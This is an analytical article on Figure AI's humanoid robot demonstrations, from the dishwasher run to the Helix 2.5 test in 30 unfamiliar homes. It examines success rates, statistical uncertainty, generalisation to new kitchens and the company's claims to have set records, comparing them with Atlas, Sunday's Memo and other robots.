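Researchers have found ways to reduce the number of trials needed. A sequential test checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, using a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, such as the share of dishes that end up in the right place. A graded score takes more information from each attempt, since it gives a robot that fails on the last cup more credit than one that fails on the first. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*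 describes a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. A household would still want the pass-or-fail rate, because a robot that puts away 95% of the dishes and drops the rest has not finished the job.

Simulation can also help estimate reliability. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to produce a valid confidence interval for real performance. Figure already trains System 0 in simulation, but simulating the dishwasher chore would also require modeling cameras, contact and wet dishes. Real trials would still be needed to correct for the simulator's errors.

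### Figure's defence

Figure called its results "early" and did not claim that the robot completes the chore every time. Its main claim was that a humanoid had done something new, and one genuine run is enough to support that. The Decoder accepted this reasoning, calling the run a notable improvement over earlier demonstrations if the robot really acted without human intervention.

Researchers also often report results poorly, though they have less reason than a company to promote their robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena, a project that compared robot policies at seven institutions over thousands of attempts, reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. So it would be unfair to treat Figure's silence as a sign that it had something unusual to hide.

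But Figure also presented the video as evidence of reliability in a limited sense. It listed stable grasps "through every step" and recovery from errors among the things the run demonstrated, and both concern how often something works. A two-hour test with 29 attempts would have taken planning and staff time, but Figure could have added a sentence saying how many takes it had filmed.

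## Would it work in another kitchen?

Figure has published no test of Helix 02 doing the dishwasher chore in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even a long series of error-free runs in Figure's kitchen would be weak evidence that the robot would work in a buyer's home, where the cups may be kept somewhere else and the dishwasher may not have a handle. The most useful evidence comes from Figure's tests of a newer model on other chores, and from other companies' robots.

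### What changes between kitchens

Most differences between kitchens are mainly a problem for one or two of Helix 02's three layers.

| What changes | Example | Layer it tests most | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | The cups belong in a cupboard behind the table | System 2 for the destination, System 1 for the route | The robot carries the cups to the wrong cupboard |
| Controls | A touch panel replaces buttons | Systems 2 and 1 | The machine never starts |
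| Door | The springs are stiffer | System 0 | The robot sways as it lifts the door with its foot |
| Rack | The gaps between the prongs are narrower | System 1 | A plate ends up across two slots |
| Handles | A recessed grip replaces a bar | System 1 | The fingers slip off |
| Dishes | Heavy china replaces plastic | System 1 for the grip, System 0 for the weight | A plate slips and breaks |
| Load | Someone has already half filled the machine | System 2 | Used dishes go in among clean ones |
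| Floor | A rug lies in front of the sink | Systems 1 and 0 | A foot catches the edge |

System 0 should be the easiest layer to move to a new home. It receives no camera images, so darker cupboards or brighter lights don't change its inputs, and Figure trained it on varied simulated physics.

System 1 is more likely to fail. A network trained in one kitchen can learn to rely on features that are irrelevant to the task but never changed during training. If the dishwasher always stood to the left of a window, the network might use the window's edge to locate the rack. In a kitchen without that window, the hand could end up two centimetres off, which is enough to miss a slot. Demonstrations from many kitchens weaken such accidental links, because the window's position varies between kitchens while the relation between plate and rack stays the same.

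System 2 can probably recognise most dishwashers because it was trained on internet data, but that data doesn't include where a particular family keeps its cups. The robot would have to open cupboards until it found some, or a person would have to show it where they are.

Several of these features usually change at once. With five versions each of the layout, controls, rack, handles, dishes and load, there are 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, possible combinations. Nobody could record demonstrations for all of them, so the model has to learn to deal with each feature separately and combine what it has learned.

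Some of the variation also occurs within a single kitchen, so a robot could fail even in its usual one. In its 2025 account of dishwasher loading, Figure said that every load is different, with new objects and messy starting positions. Rivière and Denain suspect that moving to a new home may even be easier than handling unfamiliar dishes, dried food or a nearly full machine. In February 2026 they noted that nobody had tested those variations.

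Figure has responded to one doubt of this kind. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, says that Tony Zhao of rival Sunday Robotics asked after the release of Helix 02 why Figure showed its robot handling only plastic tableware. Adcock replied with a video of a robot handling glassware. This separate video makes it more plausible that the robot could handle glass during the full chore, but doesn't show it doing so.

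### Epoch AI's assessment

On 10 February 2026, two weeks after Figure published the run, Rivière and Denain of Epoch AI rated how well robots could clean a kitchen after a meal. They split the job into three parts: loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and removing debris from the cooking surfaces. They rated the whole job "Significant limits in lab", the second-lowest of five grades, which means that robots have shown individual skills but under severe constraints.

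Figure had the most complete dishwasher demonstration in Rivière and Denain's survey. Its robot was about 40% slower than a person, handled only larger items, and had not been shown working in a new kitchen. They gave the low grade mainly because no robot could do all three parts, rather than because of Figure's performance. They thought dishwashing and countertop cleaning were each close to the next grade, "Validated in lab". Even that grade requires only reasonable reliability in a controlled environment.

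Besides the detergent, there is another sign that they combined several Figure demonstrations. They write that Figure connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots understand their progress, whereas in Figure's account of Helix 02, System 2 sequences the behaviours. If they did combine several demonstrations, their finding about new kitchens is stronger, because it covers more than one video.

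Their general advice was not to assume that a robot's skill transfers to new places unless a company explicitly shows that it does. Figure later disclosed that it had trained Helix 02 on data from the robot's place of use, which is a specific reason to follow that advice.

In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence wrote that developers typically design impressive demonstrations for one environment, "often with data collected in the test scene or very similar settings". The January run therefore doesn't show whether Helix 02 can work in unfamiliar homes, although one would expect it to perform worse there.

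### Thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published a test of its next model, Helix 2.5, in homes that were new to the model. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a Figure 03 picked up toys, folded towels and made beds. Adcock (2026) called working in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics" and posted four hours of footage.

Figure calls the test *zero-shot*, meaning that the homes and objects were new to Helix 2.5, though it had trained on all three chores in other places. Figure produced a separate policy for each chore from one pretrained model and used it unchanged in all 30 homes. It did not use the test results to choose between versions.

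Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the test. It used an AI model to check that none of them appeared in the task data, and people then reviewed the results. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in the homes. Before each trial, people scattered toys over the floor and furniture, put down towels without controlling how they were creased, or messed up the bed.

The robot earned no partial credit in the main results:

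| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, with the duvet spread flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet |

A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. Each chore had 140 trials with Helix 2.5 and 140 with a comparison policy that had the same design and task data but no pretraining. According to 爱范儿, the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the people scoring a trial didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. The counts below come from the Korean summary *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

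| Chore | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without pretraining as 9%, but its chart gives 8%, and press reports have copied one or the other. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports 8%, while 华尔街见闻 reports 9%. The counts work out to 8.3%, so the chart is right. This small difference changes the size of the improvement. 爱范儿 reports a gain of 522%, which matches a rise from 9% to 56%, whereas the counts give 577%.

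The toy chore had the lowest success rate, probably in part because it involved the most objects. If every trial had 14 toys and the robot's success with each was independent of the others, it would have to succeed with each toy about 94% of the time (0.4<sup>1/14</sup>) to collect them all 40% of the time. The same calculation for four towels gives 89% per towel. The robot may therefore have been better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel.

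The robot recovered from some failed attempts and still finished the chore. 智东西's report *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which the robot missed the last item on its first try, then grasped it from a different angle. When it failed to pick up part of the bedding, it could step back and reposition, or walk round to the other side of the bed. The robot would need to recover like this constantly in an unfamiliar kitchen, because its first guess about where to stand would often be wrong.

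The four hours of video probably show only some of the successful trials. The towel sequence that 智东西 watched took more than five minutes. If the other 87 successful towel trials took five minutes each, they alone would fill more than seven hours at normal speed. The published counts are therefore much more informative than the footage, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

### How precise is 56%?

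The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be 52% to 61% if all 420 trials were independent, but they probably weren't. A cramped bedroom makes every attempt in it harder, so 14 trials in one home provide less information than 14 trials in different homes.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

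Here *m* is the number of trials per home, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a home are. *ρ* is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same outcome. The average *m* is 14 for all three chores together and about 4.7 for one chore. Figure did not publish results for each home, so *ρ* is unknown. The table compares independent trials (*ρ* = 0) with fairly strong grouping (*ρ* = 0.3).

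| Chore | Success rate | Interval if independent | Interval if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | 62% | 54–70% | 50–74% |
| Toys | 40% | 32–48% | 28–52% |
| Beds | 67% | 59–75% | 56–78% |
| Total | 56% | 52–61% | 46–67% |

With *ρ* = 0.3, the 420 trials provide only about as much information as 86 independent trials. Figure could have reduced the uncertainty more by adding homes than by repeating chores in the same homes.

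Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gain from pretraining, even though the trials were grouped by home. If every trial in a home had the same outcome, a simple calculation would still put the improvement between 28 and 68 percentage points.

Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, stressed that the robot had succeeded in every one of the 30 homes, according to 爱范儿. At least one success per home is unsurprising, because in a home with 14 trials and the average success rate, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 110,000. The claim suggests that the robot did not fail completely in any home, but it could have succeeded once and failed 13 times in some of them.

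These intervals apply only to homes like the 30 that Figure rented. All 30 were in one region, and owners usually clear a house before renting it out. The reporter from 极客公园 thought they still looked like well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 suggested that real homes also have Lego on the carpet and charging cables in the sofa, and pointed out that tidying up for the robot first would defeat the purpose of buying one.

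### What Index contributed

The pretraining data came from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday work. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which the company pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning, doing laundry or working in places such as restaurants and warehouses. When Figure announced Index in August 2026, people had downloaded the app 264,000 times in 108 countries and uploaded more than 16 million videos. Figure had paid them $15 million.

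For work in an unfamiliar kitchen, the variety of the training videos matters more than their number. Every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 different handled objects and 116 different environments, which is about one new environment every nine hours. Figure filters the uploads, checks them for fraud, removes near-duplicates, rebalances the tasks and adds text descriptions. Removing near-duplicates helps because many videos of the same sink would teach the model little about other sinks.

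According to 华尔街见闻, each of the three test chores made up at most 1.90% of the pretraining data. Figure presents this as a sign that the model learned general skills instead of practicing the test chores. But 1.9% can still be a lot of practice, because people uploaded about 43,000 hours of video a day at the rate in the August announcement, and 1.9% of one day's uploads is more than 800 hours. The first Helix used about 500 hours of teleoperation in total. Figure hasn't said how many hours Helix 2.5 used or how much its filters removed, so the actual amount could be much smaller or larger.

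The comparison policy started from random values and learned only from the task data. Nothing else differed, so the comparison was a fair way to measure what Index added. It doesn't measure how much better Index is than Figure's approach for Helix 02, which started from a pretrained vision-language model. Measuring that would require testing a third policy in the same 30 homes, with a pretrained vision-language model in place of Index. Without that test, the 8% shouldn't be used to estimate how Helix 02 would do in an unfamiliar home.

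Figure also tested whether more human data would keep helping. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and kept the model size and task data the same. Each doubling of the Index data made the models better at predicting a robot's next movement. Figure used the smaller models' results to predict the largest model's error to within 0.54% of the total change in error across the range.

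This pattern is regular, but it concerns prediction error rather than success rate. A slightly better prediction of the next movement might make no difference on an easy grasp but determine whether a plate fits between two prongs. So Figure's four models aren't enough to work out how much more data it would take to raise the success rate from 56% to 90%, or whether the same data would help with dishes.

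### A Helix 02 policy trained on site

Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as a Helix 02 policy trained on site for the same chore, and succeeded about as often. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure described this as halving the cost of teaching a behaviour and widening its use thirtyfold.

The reports on this comparison include neither the chore nor the percentage. If the chore was one of the three in the 30-home test and "comparable" means roughly equal, Helix 02 would have succeeded about 40% of the time with toys, 62% with towels or 67% with beds. Figure had already shown Helix 02 tidying a living room and making a bed, so either of those chores is a reasonable guess.

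At any of these rates, Helix 02 would have failed at least about a third of the time on a chore it had learned on site. The dishwasher policy could have been better, since Figure may have given it more data or practice, or worse, since the chore has more steps. Still, the comparison gives us less reason to assume that a smooth video from a familiar room came from a reliable policy.

The meaning of the 56% is disputed. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that it shows imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that generalises should work everywhere, every time. 极客公园 also reports a milder objection from Zhao, who focused on the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability.

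Ensslen's definition combines two problems. A robot may fail to make a bed because the bedroom is new, or because it isn't yet good at making beds. If a policy trained on site fails about equally often, unfamiliar rooms may not be the main cause. The evidence for this is weak, because the two policies also differed in their pretraining and amount of task data. A better test would be to run Helix 2.5 both in the homes where Figure collected its task data and in new ones, and compare the failure rates.

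Zhao's objection is harder to answer. His company, Sunday, reports that its model ACT-2 folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. 极客公园 notes that the results aren't directly comparable, because each Sunday attempt is one garment and each Figure attempt is four towels. But at 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would still fold four in a row 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's four towels. Part of the remaining gap may be because Figure's robot was working in unfamiliar homes and had to put every towel in the basket. Zhao also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since Sunday is developing a home robot too.

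### Other robots in unfamiliar kitchens

Physical Intelligence was already testing robots in new homes before the dishwasher run. Its π0.5 model, announced in April 2025, controls two-armed robots on wheels. In one demonstration, a robot cleaned a kitchen in a home that was not in the training data. It received general tasks, such as closing the cabinets, putting items in a drawer, wiping up a spill and placing the dishes in the sink, and the model worked out the smaller steps.

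This test covers parts of the dishwasher chore that Figure's 30-home test doesn't. The robot had to handle dishes and deal with cabinets and drawers it had never seen. But it didn't need to balance on two feet, and putting a plate in a sink takes far less precision than putting it in a rack.

Rivière and Denain report that π0.5 learned from about 104 homes and performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained directly in the test homes. This comparison addresses Ensslen's objection more directly than anything Figure has published, because it indicates how much worse the robot performs in an unfamiliar home. With enough different homes in training, the difference was apparently small. However, the robot often needed more than one try, so knowing the home better would not have made it reliable.

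A later model in the series, π0.7, can follow instructions for tasks with several stages in environments it hasn't seen before, including tasks that use various kitchen appliances. It could also get a robot to fold laundry without any examples of that robot folding laundry in its training data. Both results make it more plausible that a robot could operate an unfamiliar dishwasher without practising on it first.

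The main gap in Figure's demonstrations was cutlery. Rivière and Denain mention that Sunday's robot handled cutlery and that the company claimed the skill transferred to unseen houses. That robot was at least four times slower than a person, while Figure's was much closer to human speed. No robot in their survey completed a full dishwasher cycle at Figure's speed, with cutlery and in an unfamiliar kitchen.

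### From towels to dishes

Figure did not include dishwashing in the 30-home test. The three chores have a lot in common with it, since the robot must find objects, walk between furniture and use both hands. If it can walk around a bed in an unfamiliar home, it can probably also walk around an unfamiliar kitchen table.

But none of the three chores requires the robot to open anything. Toys and towels go into an open basket, and the pillows go at the head of a bed that is in full view. In the kitchen, many of the destinations are behind closed doors, and the right door depends on the household's habits. Mistakes also matter more there because dishes can break.

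Helix 2.5 apparently dealt with each toy successfully about 94% of the time. If a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen were as reliable with each dish, it would move 25 dishes without a lasting mistake roughly 19% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.6% per dish. Dishes could be easier than toys because they start in a rack instead of all over a room, or harder because the robot has to fit them into a rack.

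Figure could run the same kind of test with dishwashers. It would have to collect dishwashing data in a range of kitchens, freeze the policy, and then count how many loads the robot completes in kitchens and with dishes that weren't in the data. It would also have to decide how to tell the robot where things go. Letting the owner point out the cupboards once would be reasonable, since a human helper would need the same information, but if Figure recorded new demonstrations in each kitchen, the kitchens would no longer be new to the policy.

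As of early December 2026, Figure does not appear to have published such a test, or any success rate for dishwashing.

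## Was it the longest autonomous task by a humanoid?

Figure claimed a record for the dishwasher run but published no success rate. If "longest" refers to duration, the claim is wrong, because another Figure robot had handled parcels for an hour in 2025. Figure probably meant something other than duration, and the run had no clear rival among humanoids on some other measures.

### Two versions of the claim

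On the page that introduced Helix 02, Figure wrote, "We believe this is the longest horizon, most complex task" that any humanoid had yet carried out on its own. Later on the page, it called the run "the most complex autonomous manipulation sequence demonstrated to date".

The later sentence omits "We believe" and doesn't mention humanoids. Taken literally, it applies to every robot that handles objects, including robots on wheels and arms bolted to a factory floor. It also drops "longest" and claims only complexity, which Figure gave no way to measure. This version would be false if any robot had done a more complex task. The hedged version is harder to disprove, since Figure could sincerely believe it held the record and be mistaken.

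Some press coverage left out Figure's hedge. Ngo's headline states as fact that Figure's humanoid "completes longest fully autonomous task". The article attributes the claim to Figure but starts the quotation just after "We believe", so readers can't tell that the company had expressed any doubt.

### An hour of parcels

In June 2025 Figure posted a video of "60 minutes of uninterrupted logistics work", in a message that the newsletter Superintelligence reproduced. In it, a Figure 02 robot running the first version of Helix stood at a conveyor and turned parcels so their barcodes faced down towards a scanner. Figure later described this as an hour of fully autonomous work. The video was 15 times as long as the dishwasher run.

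It also contained far more actions. Figure's *Scaling Helix* gives an average of 4.05 seconds per parcel, or about 890 parcels in an hour. Even if each parcel counts as one action, that is more than 14 times the 61 actions in the kitchen. Figure knew about this video when it claimed the record, so it can hardly have been measuring length by duration or number of actions.

The two jobs differ in how much a mistake matters. Figure reports that the robot turned about 95% of the barcodes the right way, or "above 92%" for the fastest version of the model. At those rates, between 44 and 71 parcels an hour would go through facing the wrong way, but the robot could still handle the next one just as well. In the dishwasher chore, if each action had a 5% chance of failing without being corrected, the robot would finish only about 4% of its runs.

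One way to measure this is to list the steps of a job, note which ones can't start until another has finished, and count the longest chain. For parcels the chain has about three steps: pick up, turn, put down. It stays that long whether the shift lasts a minute or a week. For the dishwasher it has roughly eight:

1. Open the door.
2. Take out a clean plate.
3. Carry it to the cupboard.
4. Put it away.
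5. Once the rack is empty, pick up a used plate.
6. Put it in the rack.
7. Shut the door.
8. Start the machine.

Eight is much less than 61 because most of the other actions repeat these steps with another dish. But counting only eight understates the difficulty, since the chore is complete only if the robot has dealt with every dish, whereas handling the 890th parcel doesn't depend on handling the first.

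The two jobs also require different amounts of memory. Figure gave the parcel model a record of the robot's recent positions and a short visual memory, which tracked the sides of a parcel it had already inspected. Earlier versions often paused for a long time because the model had no way to track how long it had been in the same state. A memory of several seconds is enough for parcels, but in the kitchen the robot had to keep track for minutes of whether it was emptying or filling the rack.

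### Ten-hour shifts and a treadmill

Figure's robots had worked even longer in a car factory. According to 凤凰网科技's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026), Figure 02 worked ten-hour weekday shifts at BMW's Spartanburg plant in 2025. Over 11 months, it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Figure estimated that the robot walked over 1.2 million steps, or more than 200 miles.

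These totals work out to one part every 50 seconds and about 13 steps per part, so the robot was repeating a short loop. They also cover a whole deployment, and the robot may have had human help during a ten-hour shift. The BMW work is therefore weaker evidence against the record than the parcel video, despite the larger numbers.

Distance is a poor measure of difficulty. In October 2026, Adcock announced that a Figure 03 had walked 348 miles on a treadmill in nine days (Schock, 2026, *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03*). Schock considers this evidence of durable joints, not of usefulness in everyday life. In a kitchen, distance matters because the robot has to carry things, avoid furniture and stop in the right place. Figure has not published how far the robot walked during the dishwasher run.

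### Atlas and the three prompts

The strongest earlier rival on two legs was Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas. On 20 August 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute released a video of Atlas performing what the institute called "a long, continuous sequence of complex tasks" that combined walking with handling objects (Toyota Research Institute, 2025).

Atlas sorted parts of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. It took legs from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf. It then pulled out a bin on the bottom shelf and filled it with face plates. Once the cart was empty, it turned to a large bin behind it and moved the remaining parts into a truck by the handful. It had to step, squat and set its feet wide apart. Boston Dynamics describes the video as uncut, which Figure has not said of its kitchen video.

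Boston Dynamics also gives a clearer account of how its robot recovers from mishaps. Early versions of the policy couldn't cope when a part fell on the floor or the bin's lid closed. The team recorded demonstrations of the robot recovering from such events and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. The new policies could react to these mishaps. Figure has not described any such mishap in the dishwasher run.

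However, each of the three parts of the Atlas task began with a new language prompt. If a new prompt starts a new task, Atlas performed three shorter tasks in a row, and only the longest should be compared with Figure's. The same rule could also divide Figure's demonstration into shorter tasks, since Helix 02 may have received a series of instructions too. Boston Dynamics gives no running time or action count in its text, so it is unclear how the Atlas task compares with Figure's four minutes and 61 actions.

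### A wheeled robot with 68 interactions

Ten weeks before Figure's announcement, Sunday Robotics had claimed a record with nearly the same chore. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) called it "the most complex task ever done by a robot autonomously". The company's wheeled robot, Memo, cleared a dining table, tipped out food waste, loaded a dishwasher and operated it. Sunday counted 68 interactions, 33 of them distinct, with 21 objects, and said the robot travelled more than 130 feet (about 40 metres).

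The hedged version of Figure's claim concerns humanoids, so Memo is a rival for it only if a robot with arms and wheels counts as a humanoid. Memo is a direct rival for the unhedged version, because the two companies can't both have performed the most complex sequence. Figure gave no argument that its sequence was more complex than Memo's.

Sunday reports 68 interactions and Figure reports 61 actions, but Sunday's run wasn't necessarily longer, because each company chose its own way of counting. Sunday counts "dexterous interactions" and reports travel separately, while Figure counts "loco-manipulation actions", which may include walks. If Figure's count does include walks, its robot handled things fewer than 61 times, and Sunday's lead in handling is larger than seven.

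The number of different interactions is even harder to compare. Sunday's 33 is a lot for 21 objects, so Sunday may have counted picking up a fork and picking up a plate as different interactions. Figure hasn't published an equivalent number. eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* correctly credits the 33 interactions to Sunday, but comparing that number with Figure's 61 would wrongly suggest that Figure's run was almost twice as long.

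The objects in Sunday's run were more difficult. Memo handled wine glasses, ceramic plates and metal cutlery, and at one point held two wine glasses in one hand. Figure's robot handled plastic dishes and apparently no cutlery. But Figure's robot had to balance on two feet. It also emptied the dishwasher and put the clean dishes away before loading it, while Sunday's chore began with the dirty dishes.

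TechBullion describes Sunday's run as a single rollout, meaning one continuous attempt. Sunday does not say how long the run lasted or how many attempts came before it, so its record claim has the same weakness as Figure's.

| Run | Robot | Duration | Steps | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's parcels, June 2025 | Legged humanoid, standing at a conveyor | 60 minutes | About 890 parcels at the stated pace | 92–95% of barcodes turned correctly in separate tests |
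| Atlas, August 2025 | Legged humanoid | Not stated | 3 subtasks, each with its own prompt | None |
| Sunday's Memo, November 2025 | Wheeled, with two arms | Not stated | 68 interactions, 33 of them different | None for this run |
| Figure's dishwasher, January 2026 | Legged humanoid | About 4 minutes | 61 actions | None |

### Was it the first long run from pixels to whole body?

Figure also made a narrower claim, calling the run "the first demonstration of such long horizon, end-to-end" control of a humanoid from pixels to whole body, in which a policy takes in camera images and commands the legs and arms together. Figure's earlier work on navigation does not contradict this, because the network described in *Project Go-Big* commanded the robot's walking speed and direction rather than its legs.

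Atlas is a more serious counterexample. Its policy, a network of 450 million parameters, took in images, proprioception and a language prompt. It set positions for the torso, neck, hands, grippers and feet thirty times a second. Boston Dynamics also described its policies as end-to-end and showed them five months before Figure announced Helix 02.

The two robots differ below that level. Atlas's policy used the same control interface as the company's teleoperation system, which relies on *model predictive control*. This method repeatedly calculates, from equations for the robot's physics, which upcoming movements will best reach the targets while keeping the robot balanced. In Helix 02, the trained network System 0 does this job.

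If "end-to-end" requires learned networks at every level, Helix 02 qualifies and Atlas doesn't. The distinction is legitimate but fairly technical. Helix 02 wasn't trained as a single system either, since Figure trained System 0 separately.

The word "such" also makes the claim hard to refute, because Figure can dismiss any earlier run as shorter or different in kind. Atlas moved its feet to work around a cart, a shelf and some bins, while Figure's robot crossed a kitchen with dishes in its hands and used its hip and foot on the furniture. Figure was probably the first to show a humanoid doing a multi-minute chore across a whole room with learned control of every joint, but others had already controlled a humanoid's whole body from camera images during a task with several stages.

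### Figure's later household demonstrations

In March 2026 Figure showed Helix 02 tidying a living room. The robot sprayed a dirty surface and wiped it with a towel, then threw the towel over its shoulder to free its hands. It held a bin while scooping toy blocks into it, tossed a pillow onto the sofa, and turned a remote control around in its hand to switch off the television. It also stepped sideways between the sofa and a coffee table.

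The living room task probably required a wider range of skills than the kitchen task, since it involved tools and cloth, while most of the kitchen actions moved a dish from one place to another. But Figure gave no duration, count of actions or success rate for the living room task, and did not repeat its claim to the longest task. The order of the steps also matters less in a living room, since the robot can put away the pillow before or after the blocks.

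In a later demonstration, two robots tidied a bedroom in under two minutes. They opened doors, hung up clothes, put away headphones, pushed a chair under a desk and made the bed together. This took half as long as the dishwasher run, but the two robots could have done up to four minutes of work combined.

It was difficult because the robots had to coordinate. Figure says they exchanged no messages and had no shared planner, so each had to infer from the other's movements what the other would do next. When one robot pulled the duvet, it changed the task for the other. Figure claimed another first, qualified with "To our knowledge", for a single learned network controlling several humanoids that walk and handle objects together. It published no success rate for this demonstration either.

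### Two hundred hours of parcels

In May 2026 Figure returned to sorting parcels and broke its own record for duration with a livestream that ran for more than 200 hours, although the company had planned for eight. By then the robots had handled 249,560 parcels, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). That is one every 2.9 seconds, compared with about four seconds a year earlier. The robots ran Helix 02, the same model used in the kitchen, but Figure had trained it for this job on data from their work site.

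No single robot worked for 200 hours. TechRadar reported that three robots took shifts, and TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* mentions a fourth that joined later. If three robots shared the time equally, each worked for about 67 hours. The livestream shows that Figure could keep a workstation running for more than eight days, which is useful to a warehouse but different from one robot completing a very long task.

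The robots also made mistakes with some parcels, although Human Progress, quoting Interesting Engineering, reports that there was not "a single hardware failure". According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, an outside expert noticed parcels with their barcodes facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the conveyor. She also pointed out that the robots were doing only a small part of the sorting work.

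Such errors are tolerable because each parcel requires only a short chain of dependent steps. The 200-hour livestream lasted 3,000 times as long as the dishwasher run, but handling one parcel doesn't depend on what the robot did with the previous one. The livestream is much stronger evidence of endurance than the kitchen video, though it provides little evidence of whether the robot can carry out the steps of a long chore in order.

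### Rivals up to December 2026

The Chinese company AgiBot has also streamed its robots working. In June 2026, several of its G2 robots inspected products on an electronics production line for a total of more than 64 hours over six days. They processed 17,625 pieces with a success rate of 99.99%, according to 何 (2026), in *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！*. That rate implies only one or two failures. A success rate over thousands of pieces is far more informative about reliability than a single clean run, but each piece was again a short, separate job.

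In AgiBot's next test, in early November, six G2 robots worked for 24 hours at an open convenience store in Shanghai. Two of them did not do well enough to keep working there, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). The work was more varied and less predictable than on a production line, because customers decided what happened next. But as with Figure's parcel work, several robots shared the hours, and serving one customer rarely depends on how the robot served the previous one.

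In household work, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) challenges Figure's approach more directly than it challenges Figure's record. A legged Unitree G1 tidied a kitchen it had never seen, making repeated trips across the room to gather coffee bags on the island and throw away milk and juice cartons. OpenAI's Astra model chose each step from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system also stored images of places it had visited, so it could fetch medicine that was no longer in view.

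HomeBody therefore has an explicit way to handle long tasks. It does not compete for the pixels-to-whole-body claim, because it uses separate skills in place of the middle network, which turns images into movement. If this approach keeps working on longer chores, being the first to do them with one continuous policy may matter less.

Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, reports that the San Francisco company Gatsby began offering humanoid cleaning in May 2026 at $150 per apartment. Cleaning an apartment would easily take more than four minutes, but it counts as a longer autonomous task only if no remote operator did part of the work, and a company can sell the service without meeting that condition.

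As of early December 2026, no rival appears to have published a demonstration of a single legged humanoid doing a longer household chore, with both a running time and a clear statement that nobody helped. Figure itself passed the dishwasher run's four minutes in its September tests of Helix 2.5, when one robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in an unfamiliar home. Towel folding has fewer kinds of steps than the dishwasher run, but Figure reported a success rate for it, 62%.

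Sunday has stopped competing for the most complex task. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) argues that "demos are a poor measure of progress" because each company chooses its own objects, starting conditions and rules for intervention. Sunday proposes that developers report performance together with the range of conditions they tested and the extra work each new home requires. Its laundry results follow this format. The median successful fold took 2 minutes and 13 seconds, about half the length of Figure's run. The 778 successful folds took about 30 hours in total, but Sunday reported each as a separate short task.
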